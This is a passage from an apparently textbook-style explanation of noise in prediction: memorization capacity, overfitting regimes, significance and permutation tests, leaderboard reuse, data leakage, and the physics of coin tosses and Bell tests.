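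Two forecasters can agree on the next flip and still differ in how much evidence they have. After one head in two flips, Laplace's rule gives 0.5, and another head raises this to 0.6. After 20 heads in 40 flips, it also gives 0.5, but another head raises this only to 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this difference to measure how much weight models give to earlier flips. They showed nine open models either a list of 64 flips or a summary of its counts, added 16 new flips, and measured how far the forecast moved. An ideal forecaster would treat both forms as 64 flips' worth of evidence. The models treated the list as 20 to 53 flips and the summary as 9 to 151. Models with up to 397 billion parameters were no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion.

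Models weighted the flips nearly correctly when they reasoned in writing first. Three of the open models wrote down the counts, added the new flips and answered from the total. For these models, the original 64 flips counted as 58 to 67, whether they were given as a list or a summary. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. Li and colleagues suggest that without written reasoning, models don't keep a count of their evidence and instead make a new estimate from the text each time.

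### Training error below the limit

The Bayes error limits performance on new cases. On the training data, a model can do much better than that by fitting the noise.

Suppose a researcher uses k features, all random numbers, to explain n outcomes that are pure noise. Least squares finds the weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, that best fits the outcomes. Once their average is subtracted, the outcomes form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the features span k of those dimensions. Noise has no preferred direction, so on average a share k/(n − 1) of the vector's squared length lies in the dimensions the features span. The fit therefore "explains" that share of the variance in the training data.

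With 101 cases and 50 features, the model explains half the variance in the training outcomes on average, although the features are unrelated to them. With 100 features, it fits the training data exactly, including the noise, which is called *interpolation*.

Deep networks can fit noise on a large scale. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that networks could perfectly learn random labels for a standard image collection, using the same training settings as for the real labels. The paper also varied the share of random labels in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As that share approached 100%, the error on new images rose to 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

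This result was a problem for a common explanation of why networks work on real data, which is that they can represent only simple rules. A model with that limit can't fit noise, so a good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this can't account for the success of deep networks. A network limited to simple rules would have had a high training error on the random labels, but these networks had almost none, and the same networks still predict well when the labels are real.

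A network trained on randomly labelled images can still learn something useful about the images, because only the labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that were trained first on randomly labelled images and then on new images from the same collection. The first stage sometimes helped with the second, but in other settings it hurt because the network's later layers had become too specialized.

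### How much noise a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much noise a language model can store. They generated sequences of 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. No pattern connects one sequence to another, so a model can predict a training sequence better than chance only by storing information about it.

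The number of stored bits is the total entropy of the training data minus the trained model's total log loss on it. That log loss is also the number of bits needed to encode the data with the model's help. Morris and colleagues trained models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of increasing size. Each model stored small datasets completely. On larger datasets, the number of stored bits levelled off, and they took the highest number as the model's capacity.

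Capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling each parameter's precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision didn't go towards memorization. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

One model with 6.9 million parameters had a capacity of about 25 million bits, enough to store some 36,000 sequences of 704 bits each. If it trained on four million sequences, it could store at most about 6 bits of each on average, so its training loss would be within 1% of the entropy. As the amount of random data grows, the training loss therefore rises toward the entropy, which the loss on new sequences cannot fall below.

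The 3.6 figure depends on the setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorized random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of an existing language model.

The adapter experiments also show what a model can learn from noise without memorizing any of it. One language model needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode a new sequence of 64 random tokens, because it was predicting text. After an adapter had trained on the largest set of random sequences, new ones took about 840 bits. The model had partly learned that every token was equally likely, which cut its excess over the sequence's 704 bits of entropy from 364 bits to about 136. It had not stored any individual sequence well enough to encode it in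 fewer than 704 bits.

### What interpolation costs on new cases

Storing noise does harm only when it affects predictions for inputs the model hasn't seen. It can do so because a model often makes those predictions by extending what it stored from similar training cases.

The nearest neighbour rule does this in the simplest way, by copying the outcome of the most similar past case. With enough data, that case is so similar that its outcome has practically the same probability p of being 1. The old outcome and the new one are independent, so they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If r is the smaller of p and 1 − p, this equals 2r(1 − r). The average of r over all inputs is the Bayes error R, and the average of r² is at least R². The rule's long-run error rate is therefore

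E[2r(1 − r)] ≤ 2R(1 − R).

This is the full form of Cover and Hart's result for two classes. If R = 0.3, the error rate is at most 0.42. It is exactly 0.42 on the 70/30 coin, because r is the same on every toss. Probability matching has the same error rate, since copying a past toss also produces heads 70% of the time. In the two-input problem, the bound is 0.375 and the rule's actual error rate is 0.33.

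Voting among several neighbours, as in Stone's theorem, reduces this error. With three neighbours, the error on the 70/30 coin falls to about 0.39. The vote no longer reproduces every training outcome, so it does not interpolate the training data.

Memorizing a fair coin's training flips can't change a model's error rate on new flips, but it can raise the log loss by making the model overconfident. If the model gives one side a probability of 0.99 on each new flip, its average log loss is 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit if it gives each side 0.5.

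### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Fitting noise in the training data is called *overfitting*. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) divides it into three types, according to how an interpolating method's expected loss on new cases changes as the amount of training data grows. In *benign* overfitting, the loss still approaches the irreducible loss. In *tempered* overfitting, it settles at a higher but finite level, as it does for the nearest neighbour rule. In *catastrophic* overfitting, it grows without limit, or a classifier ends up no better than chance.

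The example with random features can produce all three. The table below assumes 101 training cases, independent and normally distributed features, and noise with a variance of 1. With more than 100 features, many weighted sums fit the training data perfectly. The calculation uses the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

| Random features | Training variance explained | Expected squared error on new cases |
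|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.01 |
| 50 | 50% | 2.04 |
| 95 | 95% | 25.0 |
| 105 | 100% | 26.3 |
| 200 | 100% | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1.02 |

The error is largest when the number of features is close to the number of cases. The model then has little or no choice of weights, and fitting the noise requires very large weights, which produce extreme predictions for new cases. With 10,000 features, the model can fit the noise using thousands of tiny weights. Their effects on a new case mostly cancel, so the prediction stays close to the average outcome.

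The effect of more data on the error depends on how the number of features grows. If there are always four more features than cases, the error increases roughly in proportion to the number of cases (catastrophic overfitting). If there are twice as many features as cases, the error settles at about 2 (tempered overfitting). If the number of features is the square of the number of cases, the error approaches the irreducible loss of 1 (benign overfitting).

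Benign overfitting is easy in this example because there is nothing to learn. If one of the 10,000 features did affect the outcome, the fit would recover only about 1% of its effect on average, because it would spread the effect over the irrelevant features as well. To learn a pattern while absorbing noise harmlessly, a method must fit the two with different combinations of features. For example, a few features with large variation can carry the pattern while a great many with small variation absorb the noise.

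Deep networks in practical use tend to fall in the middle category, according to *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. Fitting noise does lasting but limited harm to their predictions. The paper describes how this harm depends on the amount of noise in the training data with a curve called a *noise profile*. If every input has the same Bayes error R, the nearest neighbour rule's profile is 2R(1 − R). Its error is nearly double the minimum at R = 0.01 and equals the minimum at R = 0.5.

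The peak in the table, followed by a second fall in error, is called *double descent*. Morris and colleagues found it in language models trained on real text, and used their estimate of capacity to predict where it should occur. They kept the model the same and increased the amount of training text. The loss on held-out text got worse as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model with no room left to store each passage separately has to use what the passages have in common. This can help with real text, which has patterns, but random sequences have nothing in common beyond the frequencies of their tokens.

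## How can you tell learned structure from fitted noise?

A large model can fit pure noise exactly, so a low training error is no evidence that it has learned anything. The evidence has to come from held-out data. Even then, a good score may come from luck, from picking the luckiest of many models, or from test answers leaking into training. Several tests help distinguish real learning from these explanations, and it makes sense to start with the easiest.

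### The best constant guess

The score to beat is that of the best predictor that gives the same answer every time. That answer is the most common outcome for error rate, the average outcome for squared error, and the overall frequency of each outcome for log loss. Medical researchers often use the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case with outcome 1 than to a random case with outcome 0, with ties counted as half. Any constant predictor has an AUC of 0.5.

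A model's score means little unless it is compared with the score of the best constant prediction. If 97% of students pass a course, a model that predicts their results with 96% accuracy is worse than guessing "pass" every time. In the two-input problem, the best constant prediction has an error rate of 0.35 and the Bayes error is 0.25, so a model with an error rate of 0.30 has made half of the improvement that the input allows.

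The "best" predictor has to be defined carefully, because for any test set, some fixed list of answers will match that set perfectly. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) averages a predictor's score over all possible orderings of the test set, so that matching one particular order gives a list no advantage.

If a model beats the best constant guess by more than luck can explain, the inputs carry some information about the outcome and the model has learned part of it. A much simpler rule might still predict better. In the earlier sequence that repeats its last value 90% of the time, a neural network with 80% accuracy beats the constant guess, which gets 50%, but does worse than the rule "repeat the last value", which gets 90%. Failing to beat the constant guess doesn't prove that the outcomes are noise either, since the model may not have learned the rule.

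### Sampling error

A predictor's accuracy on n independent test cases varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is its true accuracy. For 1,000 fair coin flips this is 1.6 percentage points, so about one random guesser in 20 will score below 46.9% or above 53.1%.

Small advantages take a lot of data to detect. A common standard is that a random guesser should have at most a 5% chance of passing as a real predictor (or as a reliably bad one), and that a real predictor should have an 80% chance of passing. To meet both requirements, the true advantage δ over 50% has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, which gives

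n ≈ 2/δ².

It takes about 800 flips to distinguish a predictor that is right 55% of the time from chance, about 20,000 for one that is right 51% of the time, and about two million for one that is right 50.1% of the time. On only 1,000 flips, the 51% predictor has about a 9% chance of scoring above the 53.1% threshold, so failing to do so is very weak evidence that it is only guessing.

Comparing two models takes less data when both are tested on the same cases, because the cases on which they agree don't affect the difference between their accuracies. If two equally good classifiers disagree on 10% of 1,000 cases, that difference has a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. For two independent random guessers, it is 2.2 points. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) used such a paired test on the ten leading entries in a contest to predict the quality of photographs. On fresh data, after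 correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that the top entry differed significantly from only two of the other nine.

The formula for the standard deviation doesn't apply to *cross-validation*, a common way to use limited data for both training and testing. A researcher splits the data into five parts, for example, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. The usual error bar is calculated as if the five scores were independent, even though any two training sets share three quarters of their cases. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked these error bars on 2,047 datasets. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 55% of the time. Using the standard deviation of the five scores without dividing it by √5 raised this to about 87%.

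### Permutation tests

For a complicated procedure, it may be hard to calculate what score to expect by chance. A *permutation test* measures it instead:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real data and record the held-out score.
2. Shuffle the labels (the recorded outcomes) among the cases. This breaks any link between inputs and outcomes but keeps the number of each outcome the same.
3. Run the whole procedure again on the shuffled data, including training and any choice of features or settings.
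4. Repeat the second and third steps B times.

The result is a *p-value*:

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1).

The hypothesis being tested is that the inputs and labels are independent (*Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, 2017). If they are, and the cases are independent of one another, the real labels are one more random arrangement. The real score is then no more likely to be the best than any other, and p has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less. The extra 1 in the formula counts the real arrangement. Without it, p could be zero, which would mean that chance could never produce the result. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.001.

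A small dataset also limits how low a p-value can be. In an example by the statistician Ronald Fisher, a lady claims she can tell whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. She tastes eight cups, knowing that four had the milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so even a perfect answer has a p-value of 1/70, or about 0.014. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) gives the general rule that p can't be lower than 1/M if there are M possible arrangements.

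Keeping the trained model and shuffling only the held-out labels is quicker than retraining. However, *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that this shortcut tests only whether that particular model does better than chance, while retraining tests whether the procedure can learn anything from the data.

Retraining can also expose a faulty procedure. Suppose a researcher has 50 cases with random labels and 5,000 random yes-or-no features, picks the feature that best matches all 50 labels, and only then sets aside half of the cases as a test set. The feature will match about 75% of the test labels by luck, compared with the 50% expected of a random feature chosen without them. The same procedure also reaches about 75% after every shuffle, so the result is not unusual under the permutation test.

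A permutation test won't detect an input that reveals the answer, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis. Shuffling breaks the link between the drug and the diagnosis, so the shuffled runs score at chance level while the real run looks excellent. A low p-value also doesn't mean that an effect is large. With enough coin flips, a predictor that is right 50.1% of the time will have a tiny p-value.

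### Patterns in the errors

A model can pass all these tests and still have more to learn. If a forecaster states the true probability p(x), the errors Y − p(x) average zero at every input. So if the inputs help to predict whether a model's held-out errors will average above or below zero, the model has excess loss.

One way to check is to train a second model to predict the first one's held-out errors, then test it on other held-out cases. Suppose a model for the two-input problem always forecasts 0.65. Its errors average 0.25 after a and −0.25 after b. Adding these averages to the forecasts gives the correct probabilities, 0.9 and 0.4, and reduces the expected squared error to the irreducible 0.165.

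The size of the errors, by contrast, can follow a pattern even when the forecast is optimal. The Bayes-optimal forecaster's squared error averages 0.24 after b and 0.09 after a because the outcome is less certain after b. No forecast from the same inputs could remove this difference by reducing the error after b.

In a sequence, errors may depend on earlier errors. If n outcomes are independent, the measured correlation between each error and the next has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so for 1,000 outcomes, a correlation above 0.06 or below −0.06 is suspicious. A forecast that always gives each value a probability of 0.5 fails this test badly on the sequence that repeats its last value 90% of the time, because its errors have a correlation of 0.8.

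This kind of check finds only the patterns someone looks for. For example, when the outcome is whether two fair coins match, checking one coin at a time finds nothing. But running more checks raises the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent checks of pure noise, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

### Description length

A model that has memorized noise must store it somewhere, and a fair test can count that storage against the model. *Minimum description length*, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, does this by measuring the length of a message that conveys the outcomes to someone who already has the inputs. The sender may use a model to shorten the message, but the receiver needs the model too, so its description counts towards the length. The model has found structure if the total is shorter than the best message without it.

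A *two-part code* sends the model first and then the outcomes, encoded with the model's help:

total length = L(model) + L(outcomes given the model).

The second term is the model's total log loss in bits. A model that lists all the outcomes reduces this term to zero, but the list makes the first term at least as long as the original data.

A *sequential code* doesn't send a model at all. The sender forecasts each outcome from the earlier ones, encodes it using that forecast, and then updates the forecast. The receiver has the same earlier outcomes and can repeat every step. The cost of learning shows up as higher log loss on the early outcomes, when the forecasts are still poor. With Laplace's rule, the total for k heads in n flips is

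log₂[(n + 1) × C(n, k)] bits,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k heads among n flips.

The table shows the length of the message for 100 coin flips with either 70 or 55 heads.

| Code | 70 heads (bits) | 55 heads (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 100 |
| Two-part, exact share of heads | 94.8 | 105.9 |
| Two-part, share to the nearest tenth | 91.6 | 103.5 |
| Sequential, Laplace's rule | 91.3 | 102.3 |

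Stating the exact number of heads in 100 flips takes 6.7 bits, because there are 101 possibilities. With 70 heads, knowing the share saves 11.9 bits, more than it takes to send. With 55 heads, a forecast of 0.55 fits the flips better than 0.5 but saves only 0.7 bits, less than it takes to send. Rounding the share to the nearest tenth shortens the message in both cases, because the later digits describe mostly noise.

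For neural networks, the choice of code matters much more. At 16 bits per parameter, the 6.9-million-parameter model from the memorization experiments would take 110 million bits to send. If the model saved a tenth of a bit on each outcome, the two-part code would need over a billion outcomes to break even. A sequential code avoids sending the parameters. For example, the sender trains the network on the first thousand cases, uses it to encode the next thousand, retrains on all two thousand, and so on. Each outcome's log loss comes from a network that was not yet trained on it, so almost the whole dataset serves as held-out data.

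Saved bits also measure the strength of the evidence, because a sequential code is equivalent to a betting strategy. On the flips with 70 heads, the code saves 8.7 bits. By Ville's theorem, the chance of saving at least that much with a fair coin is at most about 1 in 430, even if someone watches the flips arrive and stops whenever the result looks good. A direct calculation gives stronger evidence here, because the chance of 70 or more heads is about 1 in 25,000, but it is valid only if the number of flips was fixed in advance.

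Failure to compress the data shows only that one set of models didn't find a pattern. The output of a pseudorandom generator has a very short description, its program and seed, but a learner may have no practical way to find it. (*Epiplexity*, a recent measure of learnable structure, adapts the two-part code to learners with limited computing time.)

### Picking the best of many

All these tests can fail if someone uses the test results to decide which model to report. Suppose 1,000 people guess the same 1,000 fair coin flips at random. They will average about 50%, but the best will get about 55%. The table gives the expected best score for different numbers of guessers.

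| Random guessers | Best score on 1,000 flips | Best score on 10,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 51.3% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 51.6% |
| 10,000 | 56.1% | 51.9% |

The best of k guessers scores at most about √(2 ln k) standard deviations above the average. This bound grows very slowly with k, so a few dozen attempts inflate the best score by much of the amount that thousands would, and adding test data reduces the inflation more than making fewer attempts does.

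Taken alone, a score of 55.1% on 1,000 flips has a p-value of about 0.0006. The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies this by the number of attempts, which gives an unremarkable 0.6. The correction requires a count of the attempts, and researchers often don't record the versions they abandoned. Testing the best guesser on new data works even without that count. Its expected score on the next 1,000 flips is 50%.

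Roth measured how much selection raises reported scores, on datasets with a median size of about 1,900 cases. Training usually involves random choices that depend on a starting number, the *seed*. Training a model with ten seeds and reporting the best result raised the AUC by an average of 0.045. Using test scores to choose among different models raised it by 0.040. Roth estimates that about 90% of the selection effect at these sizes came from noise. The gain from choosing a seed disappeared by 5,000 cases. Some of the gain from choosing a model remained at 100,000 cases, because some models were better than others.

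News reports can select winners in the same way. In October 2026, a man in the Chinese province of Shaanxi collected 5.08 million yuan from a lottery after using AI to help pick his numbers. According to the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *陕西一男子借助AI买彩票，中了508万元，本人回应* (2026), he had used AI to write a program that chose 20 numbers out of 80. He adjusted the selection by hand, considering features such as repeated and consecutive numbers, and placed six bets of 11 numbers each. In the draw on 28 August, one of the bets contained ten winning numbers, the only ten-number win in the country that night.

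The game draws 20 numbers from 80, and the newspaper listing in 新快报's *福彩开奖信息* (2026) gives the ones that came up. A player who picks ten numbers wins the top prize if all ten are among them. The odds of this are

C(20, 10)/C(80, 10) = 1 in 8,911,711.

Each bet of 11 numbers contains 11 combinations of ten, so the man had 66 combinations. His chance of a top prize was at most 66 in 8,911,711, or about 1 in 135,000.

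That is very unlikely for one player on one night, but he is in the news because he won. If players across the country enter 8.9 million random combinations, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them matches all ten numbers, and the lottery holds a draw almost every day. If a tenth of the combinations come from AI, about a tenth of the top prizes will go to people who used AI. To find out whether AI helps, someone would have to compare the win rates of tickets chosen with and without it, including the losing ones. Yicai's report warns that the win was a chance event and that AI doesn't improve the odds.

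### Reusing a test set

Selection becomes more powerful when people can use the result of each attempt to improve the next. Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, gives participants test cases without their outcomes. It publishes scores on some of these cases during the contest and uses the rest for the final ranking.

Blum and Hardt describe a way to climb the public ranking without learning anything. A participant submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50% on the public cases, and takes a majority vote among them for each case. Each kept list is slightly better than chance on the public cases, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 public cases, the vote should get about 61% of the public cases right, while the best single list would get about 52.6%. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels,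 4,000 of them public. The public score became strongly biased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%.

Their remedy, the *Ladder*, reveals less by publishing a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.01, the published error rate can improve at most about 100 times, however many lists the participant submits. The history of feedback can therefore be described briefly, and the proof uses this to limit how much anyone can learn about the hidden labels. The error of the published best score grows at most like (log k/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test cases, compared with √(k/n) for an ordinary leaderboard under attack. No method can do better than (log k/n)^(1/2).

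The Ladder is weaker when participants open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Reusing a test set doesn't always do much harm. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from the photograph contest, the ranking barely changed because there had been little overfitting to correct. They suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are already, in effect, following the Ladder's rule.

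### Leakage

*Leakage* is any route by which information that won't be available for new cases gets into training or testing. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. By May 2024, the count on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts don't show how common leakage is overall, because they combine very different reviews. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their count a lower bound, because most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code.

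Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers in leading journals had reported that complex models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. All the papers that made this claim had leakage. Once the researchers corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

The harm from data leakage depends on what leaks. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, compared clean and leaky versions of the same procedures on eight datasets. In one experiment, Sharma assigned each case a meaningless category, then replaced the category with the average outcome of its cases. When the averages included the test cases, this feature raised the AUC by 2.4 points. The effect came from small categories, where each test case's own outcome makes up a large part of the average.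 In a follow-up with logistic regression, the gain was 5.9 points with about two cases per category and 0.6 points with fifty.

Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data raised the AUC by 1.5 points on average. The increase was larger for random forests (2.6 points), which are good at memorizing individual cases, than for logistic regression (0.7 points). Using the test labels to choose features raised the AUC by 1.9 points in datasets to which Sharma had added at least 150 noise features. Roth found a similar increase of 1.8 points in datasets with many features relative to the number of cases, but almost none in ordinary datasets.

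In both studies, leaks that involved no outcomes made little difference. Rescaling the inputs using the test cases as well as the training cases had almost no effect on the AUC, and filling in missing values with the median had almost none in Sharma's test. Other methods of filling in values may not be safe. Sharma removed the values at random, whereas one of the civil war papers lost its main result because it had filled in the training and test data together.

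Copies are a particular problem for models trained on large public collections. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examined tests in which models answer questions about microscope images of tissue. On two of the tests, the highest published scores came from models whose training data included over 90% of the test cases. Because of this overlap, those scores can't show how well the models would do on new patients, though the overlap may not have caused the high scores. The audit found no overlap for some other models, but it could only check for matching case identifiers, which some training data lacks.

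A suspiciously good score is often the first sign of leakage. If a model's error is lower than a careful estimate of the Bayes error, either the estimate is wrong or the model uses information it shouldn't have.

### Dependent examples

Related cases can cause leakage even when none are exact copies. If a dataset contains several images of each patient and a researcher splits it at random, most test patients will also appear in the training data. The model can then do well on the test by recognizing patients. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that whether this counts as leakage depends on the researcher's claim. The test is valid if the model will be used only on new images of the same patients, but not if it has to diagnose new patients.

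Dependence also makes sampling error larger than the usual formula suggests. If 1,000 test cases come in groups of m, and whether the model is right has a correlation of ρ within each group, they are worth only about

1,000/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 180 cases. The standard deviation of a random guesser's accuracy is then 3.7 points instead of 1.6, and a score of 55% is no longer surprising.

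Permutation tests have the same problem, because shuffling the labels one by one destroys the similarity within groups as well as any link to the inputs. The shuffled scores then vary too little, so chance results look significant. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) shows that this shuffle gives invalid p-values when simulated examples come in batches, and replaces it with one that accounts for the batches.

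The usual solution is to keep related cases together, by putting all of a patient's data in either the training set or the test set. For data collected over time, the test cases should come after the training cases. In Roth's experiments, random splits overstated the AUC by an average of 2.3 points on datasets that changed over time, and by almost nothing on the others.

Keeping groups together only works if the researcher knows what the groups are. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leakage in biomedical data, gives an example in which holding out entire studies was not enough. Public databases can contain the same or nearly the same samples under several studies, so the training data may include part of a study held out for testing.

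## Is the randomness in the world or in what the model is not shown?

In the two-input problem, a wheel decides the outcome, and a predictor that sees where the wheel stops never makes a mistake. The Bayes error of 0.25 applies only to predictors that see the letter alone. Much of the noise in real data may likewise come from quantities that determine the outcome but that nobody recorded. Even the coin toss is an example, because a coin in the air follows the laws of mechanics. Quantum measurements appear to be different, because physicists have strong evidence that no extra input would make them predictable.

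### The mechanics of a coin toss

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed an idealized coin that has no thickness, starts heads up, spins end over end without air resistance and lands without bouncing. Mahadevan and Yong summarize the result in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (2011). A coin tossed upward at speed u stays in the air for 2u/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it spins at ω radians per second, it turns through 2uω/g radians. It lands heads up if this angle is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns, and tails up otherwise.

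For example, a coin thrown upwards at 2.45 metres per second is in the air for half a second. At 20 turns per second it makes 10 turns and lands heads up. At 21 turns per second it makes 10½ and lands tails up, so a 5% change in spin reverses the result. If the coin makes 40 turns, a change of just over 1% is enough to reverse it.

People can't control a throw this precisely. Their throws vary across many narrow bands of speed and spin that alternate between heads and tails, and each side gets about half of the range, so the chance of heads is close to one half for almost any vigorous thrower. But the statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper, and according to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), a coin launched in exactly the same way landed the same way.

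Coins thrown by hand also wobble. In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery showed that this gives a small advantage to the side that starts on top. Imagine an arrow sticking straight out of that side. During the flight, the arrow circles around a fixed direction, the axis of the coin's angular momentum, and keeps a constant angle ψ to it. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) gives the height of the arrow's tip as

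cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ,

where θ goes from 0° to 360° with each circle. The starting side is on top whenever this number is positive. If the coin turns exactly end over end, ψ is 90°, the first term is zero, and each side is on top half the time. At other angles the first term is positive, so the starting side is on top for longer. For a vigorous toss, the catch comes at an effectively random point in the cycle, and the chance of landing on the starting side is

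p = ½ + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ)

when ψ is between 45° and 135°. This gives 0.502 at 85°, 0.510 at 80° and 0.608 at 60°. Below 45°, the coin wobbles without ever turning over. From high-speed film of 27 tosses, Diaconis and his colleagues estimated that p is about 0.51 for ordinary throws.

### What the starting side is worth

By the earlier formula, it takes about 20,000 tosses to tell a 51% same-side rate from chance. The statistician Karl Pearson tossed a coin 24,000 times but did not record the starting side. Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku knew the starting side for all of their 40,000 tosses, but only Larwood's half showed a clear bias. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, therefore collected 350,757 tosses from 48 people, nearly all of them on video. The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8% of the time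 (95% interval 50.6% to 50.9%), and came up heads 50.0% of the time.

Individual same-side rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%. The rate also fell with practice, from an estimated 51.5% at the start to almost 50% after about 10,000 tosses, perhaps because people learned to throw with less wobble. The throwers knew what the experiment was testing, so some could have influenced their results, though Bartoš and colleagues think this unlikely. Without the four people with the highest rates, the average was still 50.6%.

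Knowing the starting side lowers the Bayes error from 0.5 to about 0.492, and the irreducible log loss from 1 bit to 0.9998 bits. Someone who bet a dollar at even odds on the starting side in each of 1,000 tosses would win about $15 on average. If a person chooses the starting side at random and hides it, the advantage disappears, because the wobble then favours heads as often as tails.

The tosses in the experiment were not quite independent either. To simplify the recording, people started each toss with the same side up as the last one had landed. A predictor that only repeated the last result would have been right 50.8% of the time.

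### What measuring the throw could add

In Keller's model, a predictor that knows the exact speed and spin is never wrong. Real instruments have some error, and its effect depends on how many times the coin turns. Suppose the number of turns calculated from the measurements has a normally distributed error, and throws vary by many turns. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of a turn, the best guess is wrong 16% of the time. At a quarter of a turn, it is wrong 38% of the time, and at half a turn, 49.7%. Measuring to within 1% is therefore useful for a coin that turns 10 times, but the best guess is still wrong 48% of the time for one that turns 40 times.

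Gamblers have used this kind of measurement at roulette, where casinos traditionally accept bets for a while after the ball starts moving. The ball leaves the outer rim when it slows to a certain speed, so timing its laps helps predict when and where it will drop. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, tested this on a casino-grade wheel with 37 pockets. Random bets lose 2.7% of the stake on average, whereas bets based on their predictions had an expected gain of at least 18%.

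Such a gain can come from a tiny improvement in accuracy. A bet on a single pocket pays 35 to 1, so a player who is right 3.3% of the time instead of 2.7% makes an average profit of 18% of the stake. The outcome is still mostly noise to this player, because the ball's bounces depend on details that the measurements don't capture.

### What Bell tests rule out

In quantum theory, even a complete description of a particle usually gives only the probabilities of a measurement's results. One possible explanation is that hidden properties fix the results in advance. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test a large class of such explanations.

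In a Bell test, a source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Each of them chooses between two measurements, numbered 0 and 1, and gets a result of +1 or −1. Suppose the particles carry instructions that fix every result: a₀ and a₁ for Alice's two measurements, and b₀ and b₁ for Bob's. Now consider the quantity

S = a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁).

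Bob's two numbers are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is zero and the other is 2 or −2. S is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair of particles, and its average can't be above 2. Instructions that fix only the probabilities of the results don't help, because they are equivalent to a random mixture of definite instructions. (Randomized guesses failed to beat the Bayes error for the same reason.)

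Quantum theory predicts an average of 2√2, or about 2.83, for suitable pairs of particles. In an equivalent game, Alice and Bob win if their results match, unless both choose measurement 1, in which case they win if the results differ. They can win at most 75% of the time on average with instructions, but about 85% with quantum particles. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) reviews decades of experiments that exceeded the limit of 2, including recent ones that closed all the major loopholes.

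These experiments rule out every theory that combines two assumptions. The first is *locality*: neither Alice's nor Bob's result depends on what the other does, so any connection between the results comes from the particles' shared past. The second is *freedom of choice*: the choice of measurement is independent of the hidden properties.

Deterministic theories are still possible if one of these assumptions is false. Hidden influences might travel between the particles faster than light. Del Santo and Gisin describe an experiment over 18 kilometres which found that such influences would have to travel at at least about 10,000 times the speed of light. Or the hidden properties might be correlated with the experimenters' choices, an idea called *superdeterminism*.

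### Could a better theory predict more?

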